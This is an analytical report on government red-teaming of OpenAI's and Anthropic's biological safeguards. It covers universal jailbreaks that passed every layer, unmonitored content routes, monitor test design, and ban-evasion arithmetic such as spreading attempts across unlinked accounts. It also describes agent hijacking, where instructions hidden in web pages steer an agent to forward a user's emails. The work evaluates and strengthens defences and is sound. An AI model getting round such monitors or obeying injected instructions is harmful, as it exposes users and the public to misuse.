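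The access was similar in depth, but Anthropic describes the same resources for both institutes, whereas OpenAI says UK AISI received the policy text and monitor reasoning because of their longer collaboration. Anthropic supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They could also use the helpful-only versions to measure how harmful an answer was.

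OpenAI shared its monitors' written reasoning, while Anthropic shared its classifiers' scores as the testers worked. Testers can use a score to tell whether a change to an attack has brought it closer to success, which makes it easier to improve the attack step by step. Written reasoning may explain the effect of a change, but it is harder to compare across thousands of attempts.

Anthropic's documentation covered more than the materials on OpenAI's list. It included the safeguards' architecture, known vulnerabilities, internal safeguards reports, and detailed content policies with specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. The institutes also questioned Anthropic's assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it monitored released models and how quickly it could respond. UK AISI recommends reviewing a developer's whole argument, and this review came closer to that.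 But Anthropic, like OpenAI, supplied the definitions of prohibited content, which limited the review's independence in the same way. Anthropic did not mention in its post whether it suspended account bans.

The testers found a range of vulnerabilities, including several universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

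Anthropic concluded that deeper access makes government red-teaming more effective. The results are consistent with that, but neither company gave a comparable team shallow access to the same safeguards for comparison. Anthropic also credits sustained contact, with daily communication during critical periods, and does not separate the benefit of access from the benefit of the extra time and conversation.

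## How UK AISI found weaknesses and OpenAI repaired them

From May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August, UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes and reported what it found, OpenAI made repairs, and UK AISI attacked the new versions. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week, as needed, and UK AISI worked directly with OpenAI's technical staff on particular problems.

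### One round of testing and repair

UK AISI's testers looked for ways past the prototype by hand, reading the response to each attempt and deciding what to change. They also used automated attacks, in which software generates and tries many variations. Once a method worked on one biological query, the testers could try it on others to see whether it was universal.

UK AISI then reported the weakness to OpenAI. OpenAI calls these reports detailed but has not published any, since they could help attackers. In software security, a vulnerability report explains what the fault is, how to trigger it and what an attacker would gain. In September 2025 UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that bug bounties could strengthen AI safeguards the way vulnerability disclosure strengthens software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard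 Bypass Threats*. But a jailbreak can be harder to reproduce than a software fault because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Engineers may have to repeat an attack many times to learn how reliably it works.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Unlike most people who find jailbreaks, UK AISI met regularly with the people who could fix them.

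OpenAI then triaged each report, deciding whether it described a real failure and how to deal with it. OpenAI has explained its triage procedure only for weaknesses that emerge after launch, and it does not say whether the same team handled UK AISI's reports. Some apparent jailbreaks may turn out to be disagreements about policy. In a separate campaign, for example, for each of the 16 most serious submissions, OpenAI either patched the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

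After a repair, the testers had reason to try both the original attack and variations on it, because a repair that recognises only the original wording may let a reworded version through.

The testers attacking the safeguards worked for a different organisation from the engineers building them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends this kind of separation because it reduces the risk that builders and testers share blind spots. Weekly contact may weaken the separation a little. Testers who help engineers understand a problem learn how the engineers think, which should speed up repairs, but they may also come to accept some of the engineers' assumptions.

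### Why testing started on o3

UK AISI ran its early tests on o3 and an older set of safeguards. OpenAI does not explain why, but timing was probably a major reason, since in May the company was still two months from releasing ChatGPT agent. The o3 model came from the same family and served as the trial run for the new protections. Starting with it let UK AISI look for faults in the parts the two systems shared and gave OpenAI time to fix them before the launch.

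Seven of UK AISI's universal attacks on o3 also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, so they must have exploited something that the two systems had in common. This could have been the models' training, the design of the monitors or the written policy, but OpenAI does not say which. OpenAI would have learned little about the agent from an attack that exploited a quirk of o3 or a fault that the newer safeguards no longer had.

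OpenAI describes the period in which UK AISI found the seven attacks as four rounds of "iteration and patching", so it is a little surprising that the attacks still worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI's account is consistent with two explanations. It may not yet have copied its patches from the older system to the new one, which would be a normal delay when a company develops two versions at once. Or the patches may have been too narrow to work on a different model, which would be more worrying because OpenAI would then have to repair the same weakness again with each new product.

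OpenAI said that it had patched all seven attacks by the launch on 17 July, so attacks that worked on an early version of the agent may not have worked on the released version. The count of seven may leave out attacks that worked on o3 but failed on the agent, so UK AISI may have found more in total.

Testing on o3 could not reveal faults in features that only the agent had. For that, UK AISI needed the agent itself.

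### Seven attacks and more than a dozen reports

OpenAI has published two counts of UK AISI's findings, and they measure different things.

| | July 2025 count | September 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI counted | Universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent | Detailed vulnerability reports |
| Number | 7 | More than a dozen |
| Period | Four rounds before the agent's launch | The whole collaboration from May to August |
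| What OpenAI says it did | Patched all seven | Triaged the reports and made several kinds of repair |

OpenAI does not explain how the two counts relate. The reports probably include the seven attacks, but one report could cover several attacks, and several reports could concern the same one. Other reports may describe faults in the product's settings or jailbreaks that defeated only one layer. If UK AISI wrote exactly one report for each attack, at least six reports were about something else, but nobody outside the two organisations knows whether it did. Adding the counts to get about 20 weaknesses would probably count some twice.

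It is also unclear how far each of the seven universal attacks got. A model-level jailbreak defeats the model's trained refusals, but a monitor may still catch the answer. An end-to-end jailbreak gets harmful content past both the refusals and every real-time monitor to the user. OpenAI said in July that the testers had attacked both its models and its monitors, and in September it mentioned universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems. Fooling a monitor achieves little if the model still refuses to answer, so some of the seven attacks may not have produced dangerous information on their own. OpenAI was more specific about gpt-5-thinking in August, when it reported several model-level jailbreaks and one that passed every layer.

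OpenAI credits UK AISI with the seven universal attacks. VentureBeat's coverage confuses this by describing UK AISI's work under the same heading as that of 16 biologists from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, who worked on a separate campaign. VentureBeat also wrote that UK AISI could read the agent's reasoning, whereas OpenAI says it gave UK AISI access to the reasoning of its monitors.

When OpenAI announced in July that it had patched the seven attacks, it said it would give the testers the updated system for further testing. At launch, the claim that the patches worked therefore rested on OpenAI's own checks. A company can easily check whether a known attack still works, but has much more difficulty anticipating how a skilled attacker would change the attack after the patch. UK AISI's next round of testing was supposed to help with that.

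### Three kinds of repair

UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to make engineering changes to its products, fix how it enforced its policies, and train some of its classifiers further.

The engineering repairs were probably the simplest. If a fault lies in code or a setting, an engineer can find it, fix it and write an automatic test that will fail if the fault returns. Such repairs can be quick. CAISI reported security holes in ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

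OpenAI calls the second group "policy enforcement implementation fixes" and gives no examples. The phrase seems to refer to cases where OpenAI had a suitable rule but did not apply it properly. For example, a monitor might correctly label an answer as prohibited, but the product might then fail to withhold the answer or flag the account. Rewriting the policy would not fix that. UK AISI could not check whether a flag would have led to a ban, because bans were switched off.

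Training a classifier is less predictable because no single line of code contains the mistake. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a machine-learning model's behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's logic. Its weaknesses are therefore often harder to pinpoint, though they can still be easy to exploit. Engineers can collect examples that the classifier got wrong, label them correctly and train it on them, but they cannot be sure whether it has learned to recognise the underlying trick or only superficial features of those examples.

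Further training can also make a filter block more legitimate content. Suppose, hypothetically, that it raised the reasoning monitor's recall from the 83.8% measured in OpenAI's July test to 90% but lowered its precision from 64.7% to 60%. On a test set with 1,000 prohibited items, the monitor would catch 62 more of them, but its false alarms would rise from about 457 to 600. OpenAI would have to decide whether catching those 62 items was worth blocking another 143 legitimate ones. It faces this kind of choice whenever it makes a filter stricter. OpenAI has not said how UK AISI's findings affected the number of legitimate questions it blocks.

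A single weakness may need more than one kind of repair. OpenAI could quickly block a particular attack with a change to the product, and later train the classifier to recognise similar attacks. OpenAI does not break down the dozen or so reports by type of repair, or say that every report led to one.

### Content that bypassed moderation

Some of the weaknesses were in the product's configuration, the settings that determine how its parts work together. OpenAI says UK AISI found faults that allowed malicious content to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation.

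ChatGPT agent takes in text from users, websites and connected services, and it can produce several kinds of output. Engineers have to make sure that all of it passes through the filters, because even a perfect filter gives no protection against content it never receives.

Suppose the filters catch a share r of the prohibited content they inspect, and the product sends them a share c of all prohibited content. The share they catch overall is

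c × r.

OpenAI's test results gave an r of about 0.804 for the two filters together, as calculated earlier. If the product sends them 99% of prohibited content, they will catch 0.99 × 0.804 ≈ 0.796 of all prohibited content. The missing 1% barely changes the average, and a test on a sample of ordinary traffic could easily miss it. But an attacker who finds the unprotected route can send everything through it. For that attacker c is zero, so the filters catch nothing, however accurate they are.

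Tests of individual components cannot find this kind of fault, because testers feed examples directly to the filter. An end-to-end test, in which someone uses the complete product as an attacker would, shows whether content reaches the filters and whether the product acts on their results. An engineer reviewing the configuration might also spot a missing connection, but only if they knew the route existed. OpenAI said the end-to-end testing had been "especially beneficial".

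These findings raise a question about OpenAI's claim in July that its automated protections covered 100% of ChatGPT agent's traffic. OpenAI does not say when UK AISI found the configuration faults or whether any were in a released product. If they affected only prototypes, the claim may have been correct at launch. The filters could also have run on every conversation but missed some of the content, in which case the claim would be literally true but would make the protection sound more complete than it was.

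An end-to-end test that finds no weaknesses also becomes less informative as the product changes. Each new tool or connected service may give content another way in or out, and engineers have to connect it to the filters correctly. This is a good reason to keep testing after launch, as OpenAI and UK AISI planned.

### Using known attacks to test the monitors

OpenAI also used some of UK AISI's attacks, the universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, to improve its monitors and measure their performance.

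OpenAI does not describe the procedure, but engineers can turn an attack into a test in a few steps:

1. They combine the attack with many different prohibited requests and save the resulting conversations.
2. Experts label the content that the monitor should have blocked.
3. The engineers run each new version of the monitor on the saved conversations and record how much of that content it catches.

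Such a test lets OpenAI compare versions of a monitor on the same material and notice if an old weakness returns. This is particularly useful when a company changes its models often, because an update meant to fix one problem may undo an earlier repair.

OpenAI's July test of the reasoning monitor used a similar idea, combining borderline cases with jailbreaks that had fooled a previous version. OpenAI does not say whether the set included any of UK AISI's attacks, and it reports only a combined score of 83.8%, so the score on the jailbreaks alone could have been much higher or lower. It reused this result for GPT-5 in August, then wrote in September that it had improved the monitoring against UK AISI's jailbreaks. OpenAI may have made the improvements before the July test or after GPT-5's launch, and it has not published scores from before and after them.

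A good score on known attacks does not show that the monitor will resist new ones, especially if engineers used the known attacks to train it. OpenAI does not say whether it kept some attacks out of training.

The monitor's test score depends heavily on how the engineers divide the examples between training and testing. Suppose they apply seven attacks to 100 requests each, producing 700 conversations. If they choose 600 at random for training and test the monitor on the other 100, the training data will almost certainly include every attack, and the monitor could score well by detecting familiar ones. A harder test would train the monitor on six attacks and test it on the seventh, then repeat until each attack had been left out once. This would give some indication of how well the monitor handles an attack missing from its training data, although all seven would still come from one team.

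Seven attacks are also too few to rule out a high failure rate, even if all of them were new to the monitor and it blocked every one. A monitor that misses 35% of such attacks has about a 5% chance of blocking seven in a row, since 0.65^7 ≈ 0.049. This calculation treats the attacks as a random sample, but attackers search for whatever the monitor misses, so a real attacker would probably do better than the calculation suggests.

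UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* illustrates the difference between known and new attacks. It compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the older system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. On the newer system, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new universal jailbreak. A test built from known attacks would probably have exposed the older system's weakness, but it could not have included the method that defeated the newer one.

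The newer system was still much harder to break, so work on known attacks can be worthwhile even if it does not stop every new one. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI's Xander Davies (2025) said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test set that was hard in 2025 could therefore be too easy a year later, unless OpenAI keeps adding new attacks to it.

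### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's account leaves out three kinds of information that would help outsiders judge the repairs:

- Severity: OpenAI does not say how many prohibited requests each attack could get answered, how accurate and detailed the answers were, or which layers the attack defeated. A method that produces usable laboratory advice is much more serious than one that produces vague or incorrect text, even if both count as universal.
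- Time to repair: OpenAI gives no dates for individual reports or fixes. The one-day repair of the flaws that CAISI found is not a good guide to UK AISI's findings, because training a classifier may take much longer than correcting software.
- Results of retests: OpenAI does not say how many repairs worked at the first attempt, how many attacks returned in a modified form, or what happened when UK AISI tested the updated version of ChatGPT agent.

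UK AISI has not filled these gaps. It gave no counts or results in its September statement. Davies later said his team had found, reported and helped to fix "a number of attacks" on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. UK AISI's list of red-teaming publications includes no separate report on the biological tests.

The closest thing to a retest result is OpenAI's summary of UK AISI's opinion in September. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the collaboration, developing a universal attack that evaded the whole system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. This is good evidence that the repairs made attacks harder, but not of how much harder. It also implies that UK AISI could still find such attacks.

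OpenAI and UK AISI could have produced more precise results by using the method from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* to plot the testers' time against the requests they got answered, and repeating the measurement after each round of repairs. If, for example, the testers had needed five hours to get half the requests answered in May and 40 hours in August, readers would know that an attack took eight times as long for experts with that level of access.

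Publishing such figures need not help attackers. UK AISI published the times of 10 minutes and seven hours without naming the systems or explaining the attacks. Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones, but figures for OpenAI would still have let outsiders check how much stronger its safeguards had become.

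## The GPT-5 jailbreak that passed every layer, and the case for launching

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it disclosed that UK AISI had found a way past every layer of the model's biological safeguards. According to OpenAI, the testers found several jailbreaks that defeated gpt-5-thinking's refusals. The reasoning monitor flagged the answers from all but one, which also got past all the other protections. OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched", and that anyone developing it outside a test would have triggered numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

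UK AISI's end-to-end jailbreak apparently did not make the model less capable, since OpenAI counts it among the jailbreaks that left the model's abilities intact. This matters because an attacker gains little from getting past the safeguards if the model then gives muddled advice. FAR.AI found a possible route past GPT-5's monitoring that had this drawback.

OpenAI does not say how many harmful requests the jailbreak could get answered, and it does not call the jailbreak universal in the system card. The jailbreak may well have been universal, because in September OpenAI described universal attacks that evaded the full moderation system towards the end of UK AISI's work.

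It is also unclear whether users could have seen the answers that the monitor flagged. OpenAI designed the monitor to withhold such answers, but it wrote that the jailbreaks produced content "to the user" that the monitor "subsequently" flagged. UK AISI may have seen the answers only because OpenAI had switched off some of the blocking for the tests. If ordinary users could also see text before the monitor flagged it, the model-level jailbreaks were more serious than the term "model-level" suggests.

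OpenAI had reused ChatGPT agent's monitors for GPT-5 without testing their accuracy again, so no one could have told from its published figures how the monitors would handle UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5. Because of the shared monitors, the jailbreak might also have worked on ChatGPT agent, which had been public for three weeks. An attacker would still have had to get past the agent's own refusals, but some of UK AISI's earlier attacks had carried over from one model to another. OpenAI does not report whether anyone tried the GPT-5 jailbreak on the agent.

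### Whether OpenAI repaired the jailbreak

OpenAI said it had patched UK AISI's earlier universal attacks before launching ChatGPT agent, but it released GPT-5 while apparently still working on a fix. The jailbreak may not have worked on the released product, since UK AISI had access to prototype safeguards, but OpenAI does not say so.

When OpenAI added a section on the model's chain of thought to the GPT-5 system card in April 2026, more than eight months after the launch, it left the words "is being patched" unchanged. In its September 2025 post, the company described several repairs that followed UK AISI's reports but did not connect any of them to this jailbreak. UK AISI did not mention the jailbreak in its own statement that day.

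The system cards for two later models do not settle the matter either. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2 in December, states that OpenAI applied the safeguards described in the original card, but does not mention the jailbreak. In the card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI reported that expert red-teamers had again defeated a model's refusals on biology after sustained effort. It said the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks it had identified and verified in those red-teaming campaigns, but did not say whether it had also tested them against UK AISI's jailbreak from the previous summer.

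It matters who confirms that a jailbreak has been fixed, as UK AISI's cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.5 show. A UK AISI expert spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final version stopped the attack because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

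OpenAI probably patched the GPT-5 jailbreak. It had patched the earlier attacks, had a detailed account of this one, and had little reason to leave it unpatched. The sentence in the system card may be out of date. But none of these documents gives a date for the patch or the result of a retest, so outsiders cannot tell how long the weakness lasted or whether the patch also stopped variations on the attack.

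### OpenAI's argument for launching

OpenAI did not claim that its safeguards were unbreakable. In the system cards for both products, it acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch, and argued that the risk was small enough to accept. Together with what it wrote about UK AISI's findings, its argument has four premises:

1. Universal jailbreaks that defeat the complete system are hard to find.
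2. Anyone trying to develop one will trigger many flags.
3. The flags will lead to a ban before the attacker can cause severe harm.
4. If a finished jailbreak becomes public, OpenAI will learn about it and repair it quickly.

OpenAI also relies on its expectation that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months. This would give reviewers time to act and make a repair more likely to interrupt the attack. If so, the safeguards can fail occasionally without leading to disaster, provided no failure lasts long.

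A would-be attacker may also risk more than losing an account, since OpenAI may notify the police or ask developers to identify themselves. Someone planning a biological attack has good reason to fear this and might avoid the product altogether.

In its formal argument for launching, OpenAI says that people who seek prohibited biological content "may" get banned. It is less cautious when discussing UK AISI's jailbreak, saying that the flags would "eventually" have led to a ban. Neither word makes clear whether the ban would come before the attacker had finished the jailbreak.

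The argument also doesn't fully fit UK AISI's discovery, because OpenAI wrote it about jailbreaks that were still unknown at launch, and it already knew about this one. An outsider would have had to rediscover the jailbreak or get it from someone who knew, so leaving it unrepaired for a short time may have added little risk. OpenAI did not make that case explicitly. Its list of remaining risks covers disagreements over policy, information that users piece together gradually, the trusted access programme and misuse through the API, but not the jailbreak it was still repairing.

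By July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI was emphasising that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. These barriers work well against narrow jailbreaks. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each of ten steps, and the steps were independent, they would complete all ten about 0.1% of the time. A universal jailbreak undermines this calculation because a method that works at one step will probably work at the next. OpenAI said its automated search for universal jailbreaks had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip.

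### UK AISI's view, as OpenAI reports it

OpenAI's best evidence that universal jailbreaks had become hard to find is UK AISI's assessment. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger and that late attacks on it required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags.

The only view OpenAI explicitly attributes to UK AISI is that the safeguards had improved. Weak safeguards can improve substantially and still not be good enough for launch. OpenAI also concludes that monitoring would probably catch a malicious user and eventually lead to a ban, but this reads like the company's own inference.

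The AI Security Institute referred readers to OpenAI's post, so it presumably did not think the post seriously misrepresented its views, but it gave no assessment of the safeguards in its own words.

The flags are useful evidence, but OpenAI does not say how many there were or how they were spread over time. Reviewers could respond more easily to 100 flags on one account in an afternoon than to the same number over two months.

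A real attacker might trigger more or fewer flags than UK AISI did. Someone without the testers' inside knowledge would probably need more attempts and so trigger more. But the testers had no reason to avoid flags because bans were switched off, whereas a real attacker might work more slowly and carefully to trigger fewer.

### How the number of attempts affects the odds

An invented example shows how much the value of bans depends on the difficulty of finding a jailbreak. Suppose each attempt carries an independent 5% chance that OpenAI will ban the account. The chance that the account is still open after n attempts is

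0.95^n.

For an attacker who needs 50 attempts, this gives

0.95^50 ≈ 0.077,

so the attacker gets through about 8% of the time. If five attempts are enough, the result is

0.95^5 ≈ 0.774,

or about 77%. OpenAI's enforcement is equally strict in both cases. Bans protect well against someone who has to experiment at length, but poorly against someone who arrives with a nearly finished method.

The chance of a ban also varies between attempts, so the 5% figure does not apply equally to all of them. The chance might be much higher for a clumsy request for weapons advice and almost zero for a technique that the monitors do not recognise. An attacker who finds such a technique early can keep refining it at little risk.

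### Conditions for deterrence

The 8% figure describes the real risk only if an attacker develops the jailbreak where OpenAI can monitor the attempts. Someone who does most of the work on another company's model may then need only a few attempts on GPT-5. UK AISI's seven transferable attacks show that a method can work on more than one model, but o3 and ChatGPT agent were closely related, and an unrelated model might be much less useful for practice.

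A jailbreak that can evade every real-time monitor may trigger few flags or none. OpenAI then depends on its other scans of conversations to find accounts for review. These scans rely on the same written taxonomy as the real-time monitors, and OpenAI does not say how often they catch something the monitors missed.

OpenAI also has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person. If the attacker in the example spread 50 attempts evenly over ten unlinked accounts, OpenAI would ban only about two of the accounts on average. Its threat model for ChatGPT agent included people who use multiple accounts, take over someone else's account or return after a ban. OpenAI has measures against banned users who return but has not published how often those measures succeed.

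Delays in reviewing accounts weaken deterrence too. If each ban took effect 20 attempts after the attempt that caused it, only the first 30 attempts could close the account before the attacker finished all 50. The attacker's chance of success would then be

0.95^30 ≈ 0.215,

or about 21% instead of 8%. The extra time would be even more valuable to someone who already had a working jailbreak and needed only to ask the remaining questions.

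Finally, attackers must not share what they find. A ban stops one person, but a single successful attacker can supply everyone else. If 20 people worked independently and each needed 50 attempts, the chance that at least one of them would finish is

1 − (1 − 0.077)^20 ≈ 0.80.

So although the same enforcement stops 92% of individual attackers, at least one of the 20 would succeed about 80% of the time. This pessimistically assumes that everyone who keeps their account for 50 attempts finds a jailbreak, but it shows why the overall risk may not be low even when each attacker is unlikely to succeed.

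OpenAI responds to shared jailbreaks by patching them quickly, which works best when someone publishes or reports the method. A small group that shares a jailbreak privately would be harder to detect, although OpenAI also searches its own traffic for jailbreaks. In the system cards, OpenAI says only that it expects to discover and respond to jailbreaks that become public.

### What the enforcement test showed

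UK AISI could not test whether flags lead to bans in time, because OpenAI had disabled the bans. The direct evidence comes from the two-day exercise for ChatGPT agent, in which OpenAI reviewed and banned every active red-teamer.

OpenAI did not publish the number of people involved. If there were 16, as in one of its expert campaigns, a process that misses 17% of such attackers would have about a 5% chance of catching all of them. Catching everyone in the test would therefore not rule out a fairly high miss rate, even for people who behaved exactly like the red-teamers.

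The red-teamers were probably easier to catch than a careful attacker would be. OpenAI had told participants in its expert campaign to get the most harmful answers they could, as measured by a scoring guide, so they had reason to ask for dangerous material repeatedly and little reason to hide what they were doing.

OpenAI also selected the traffic for the exercise, whereas in normal operation reviewers have to find attackers among all the other users the system flags. Suppose a million people use the product for biology and ten of them are attackers. If the system flags all ten attackers and 0.1% of the other users, reviewers will receive about 1,010 accounts, and about 1% of those will belong to attackers. Reviewers can look at the most alarming cases first, but a cautious attacker may not be among them. The time to a ban depends on how many reviewers there are and how they order the queue,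 and OpenAI has published neither.

OpenAI reported no equivalent exercise for GPT-5, even though enforcement is harder in the API, where one account may serve many users. The company said that red-teaming had validated its system for dealing with developers and their users. It did not report how many people that system had banned or how quickly.

OpenAI could have tested deterrence more directly by running the records of UK AISI's testing through its normal enforcement process and noting when the ban would have come. A ban before the testers completed the end-to-end jailbreak would have supported OpenAI's claim that an ordinary attacker would have been stopped. OpenAI may have done something like this before stating that the account would eventually have been banned, but it does not explain the basis for that statement.

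### Who decided that the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI decided to launch, advised by its internal Safety Advisory Group. The group recommended treating gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology, and then found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It had made the same recommendation and finding for ChatGPT agent in July.

OpenAI does not say how the group weighed UK AISI's end-to-end jailbreak or whether it required the repair before launch. The cards also give no maximum acceptable failure rate, so an outsider cannot tell what result from UK AISI would have led the group to find the safeguards insufficient.

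OpenAI knew that UK AISI had defeated every layer, but judged that the difficulty of the attack and the threat of bans made the remaining risk acceptable. A more cautious developer with the same evidence could have waited until UK AISI had confirmed the repair. Waiting would have delayed a major commercial release, so OpenAI had a financial reason to judge the risk acceptable.

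## What the US centre tested

CAISI took part in the biological tests of both products, but OpenAI has not published any of the centre's findings from them. CAISI's best-known finding is a security flaw unrelated to biology, which could let an outsider take over the computer session in which ChatGPT agent was working for someone else.

### CAISI's part in the biological tests

CAISI had the same ChatGPT agent prototypes and biological queries as UK AISI, but UK AISI had deeper access. OpenAI credits the seven universal attacks to UK AISI. It does not say how long CAISI spent on biology or whether CAISI itself found any weaknesses.

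CAISI had a broader role in testing GPT-5, at least formally. Under an updated agreement, it evaluated the model's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities as well as its safeguards. However, OpenAI gives results for UK AISI's testing but not for CAISI's.

In September, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had been evaluating the company's models' capabilities, including chemical and biological ones, for more than a year, but it named only UK AISI in its account of the biosecurity red-teaming. NIST confirmed that month that CAISI had worked with OpenAI to identify security issues, but did not mention biology.

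None of these documents contains a specific biological finding by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing serious, or only weaknesses that UK AISI had already reported. Or it may have given OpenAI results that both sides preferred to keep private. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, so CAISI's participation is not independent confirmation that the biological safeguards worked.

### What CAISI has published since

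The closest results CAISI has published since come from its evaluations of Chinese models, which used American models for comparison. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American models responded to 8% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, while DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94%. The announcement does not break down the 8% by model or subject, so it gives no figure for GPT-5 on biology. A common jailbreak is also a much easier test than the attacks UK AISI tailored to OpenAI's safeguards.

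CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a biological safeguard test. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and several other models on a private set of sensitive biological queries, with and without publicly known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 answered far more of the queries than the American models did, and in more detail. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, which is one reason to measure detail as well as refusals. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the results do not show how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

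CAISI's security and safeguard tests for that report included GPT-5.5, with the same protections as the public version. GPT-5.5 came out about nine months after ChatGPT agent, so the results are weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards in the summer of 2025. But they show that CAISI can publish a comparison of biological safeguards without revealing its questions.

### How agent hijacking works

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes agent hijacking as a new version of an old computer security problem, in which a system is vulnerable because it does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Current AI agents generally combine the two into one input, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email, file or website that the agent is likely to read, and the agent may follow them.

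For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotel prices, and one of the hotel pages might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The attacker does not need an OpenAI account and never communicates with the agent directly.

OpenAI calls these attacks prompt injections. It warned at launch that they could do more damage with ChatGPT agent than with its earlier products because the agent could use more tools at once. It trained the model to ignore injected instructions and added filters to detect them. The agent had to ask the user before taking certain actions, and it paused if the user stopped watching while it worked in a sensitive account, such as email or banking. OpenAI also limited what the agent could download through its command line and switched off ChatGPT's memory so attackers could not extract information from it.

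OpenAI tested how well the training worked without the other protections. When the agent was using its visual browser, it ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases. It resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, but only 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data. The version of Operator based on o3 resisted 75% on this last test.

As with the biological monitors, good scores against known attacks can be misleading. CAISI and UK AISI had shown this with agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The two institutes then developed new attacks for that model using one group of tasks and tried them on another, where the best succeeded 81% of the time.

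### The attack on ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 CAISI looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, the team used its early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities in the software around the model. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

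CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other security measures in the product blocked their use. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this early judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) After further analysis, CAISI found it could bypass those measures by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

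OpenAI does not say which part of the attack it fixed. Treating the attack as two steps, its chance of success is

P(full attack) = P(the hijack works) × P(the software exploit works, given the hijack).

OpenAI published only the attack's overall success rate, about 50%. Hijacking the agent was probably less reliable than exploiting the software flaws, since models are less predictable than ordinary software. But the attack needed both steps, so OpenAI could stop it by fixing the software flaws alone. The agent would still be just as easy to hijack, although a hijacker could do less with it.

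The speed of the repair suggests that OpenAI did something like this, since no developer has found a quick way to make agents immune to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each model.

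A 50% success rate is high enough to be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97.

An attacker could also place the same instructions where many people's agents would find them, so only a few of the attacks would need to succeed.

Repeated attempts help less if they fail for the same reason each time. In its earlier experiments, CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and rose to 80% when CAISI made 25 attempts at each task. With an independent 57% chance on every attempt, all five tasks would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so some must have been much harder for the attacker than others. OpenAI does not say how often CAISI ran the attack on ChatGPT agent, or whether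 the attack's failures were random.

### Protecting users and restraining them

In CAISI's attack, the user is the victim of a hijacking, so the result is not about biological safeguards. Those safeguards have to stop the model from giving a malicious user what they want, which calls for different defences than hijacking does.

| | Agent hijacking | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider | The user |
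| Route to the model | A website, email or file that the agent reads | The user's own requests |
| Likely victims | The user and the user's contacts | The wider public |
| Effect of asking the user to confirm an action | May stop the attack if the user notices something wrong | None, because the user would approve |
| Effect of banning the user's account | Punishes the victim | May stop the attacker |

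A model can resist hijacking but still handle dangerous biological queries badly. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, but the model answered sensitive biological queries much more often than its American competitors. Similarly, the attack on ChatGPT agent did not test whether OpenAI's filters could recognise dangerous biology, and fixing the vulnerability did not improve the filters.

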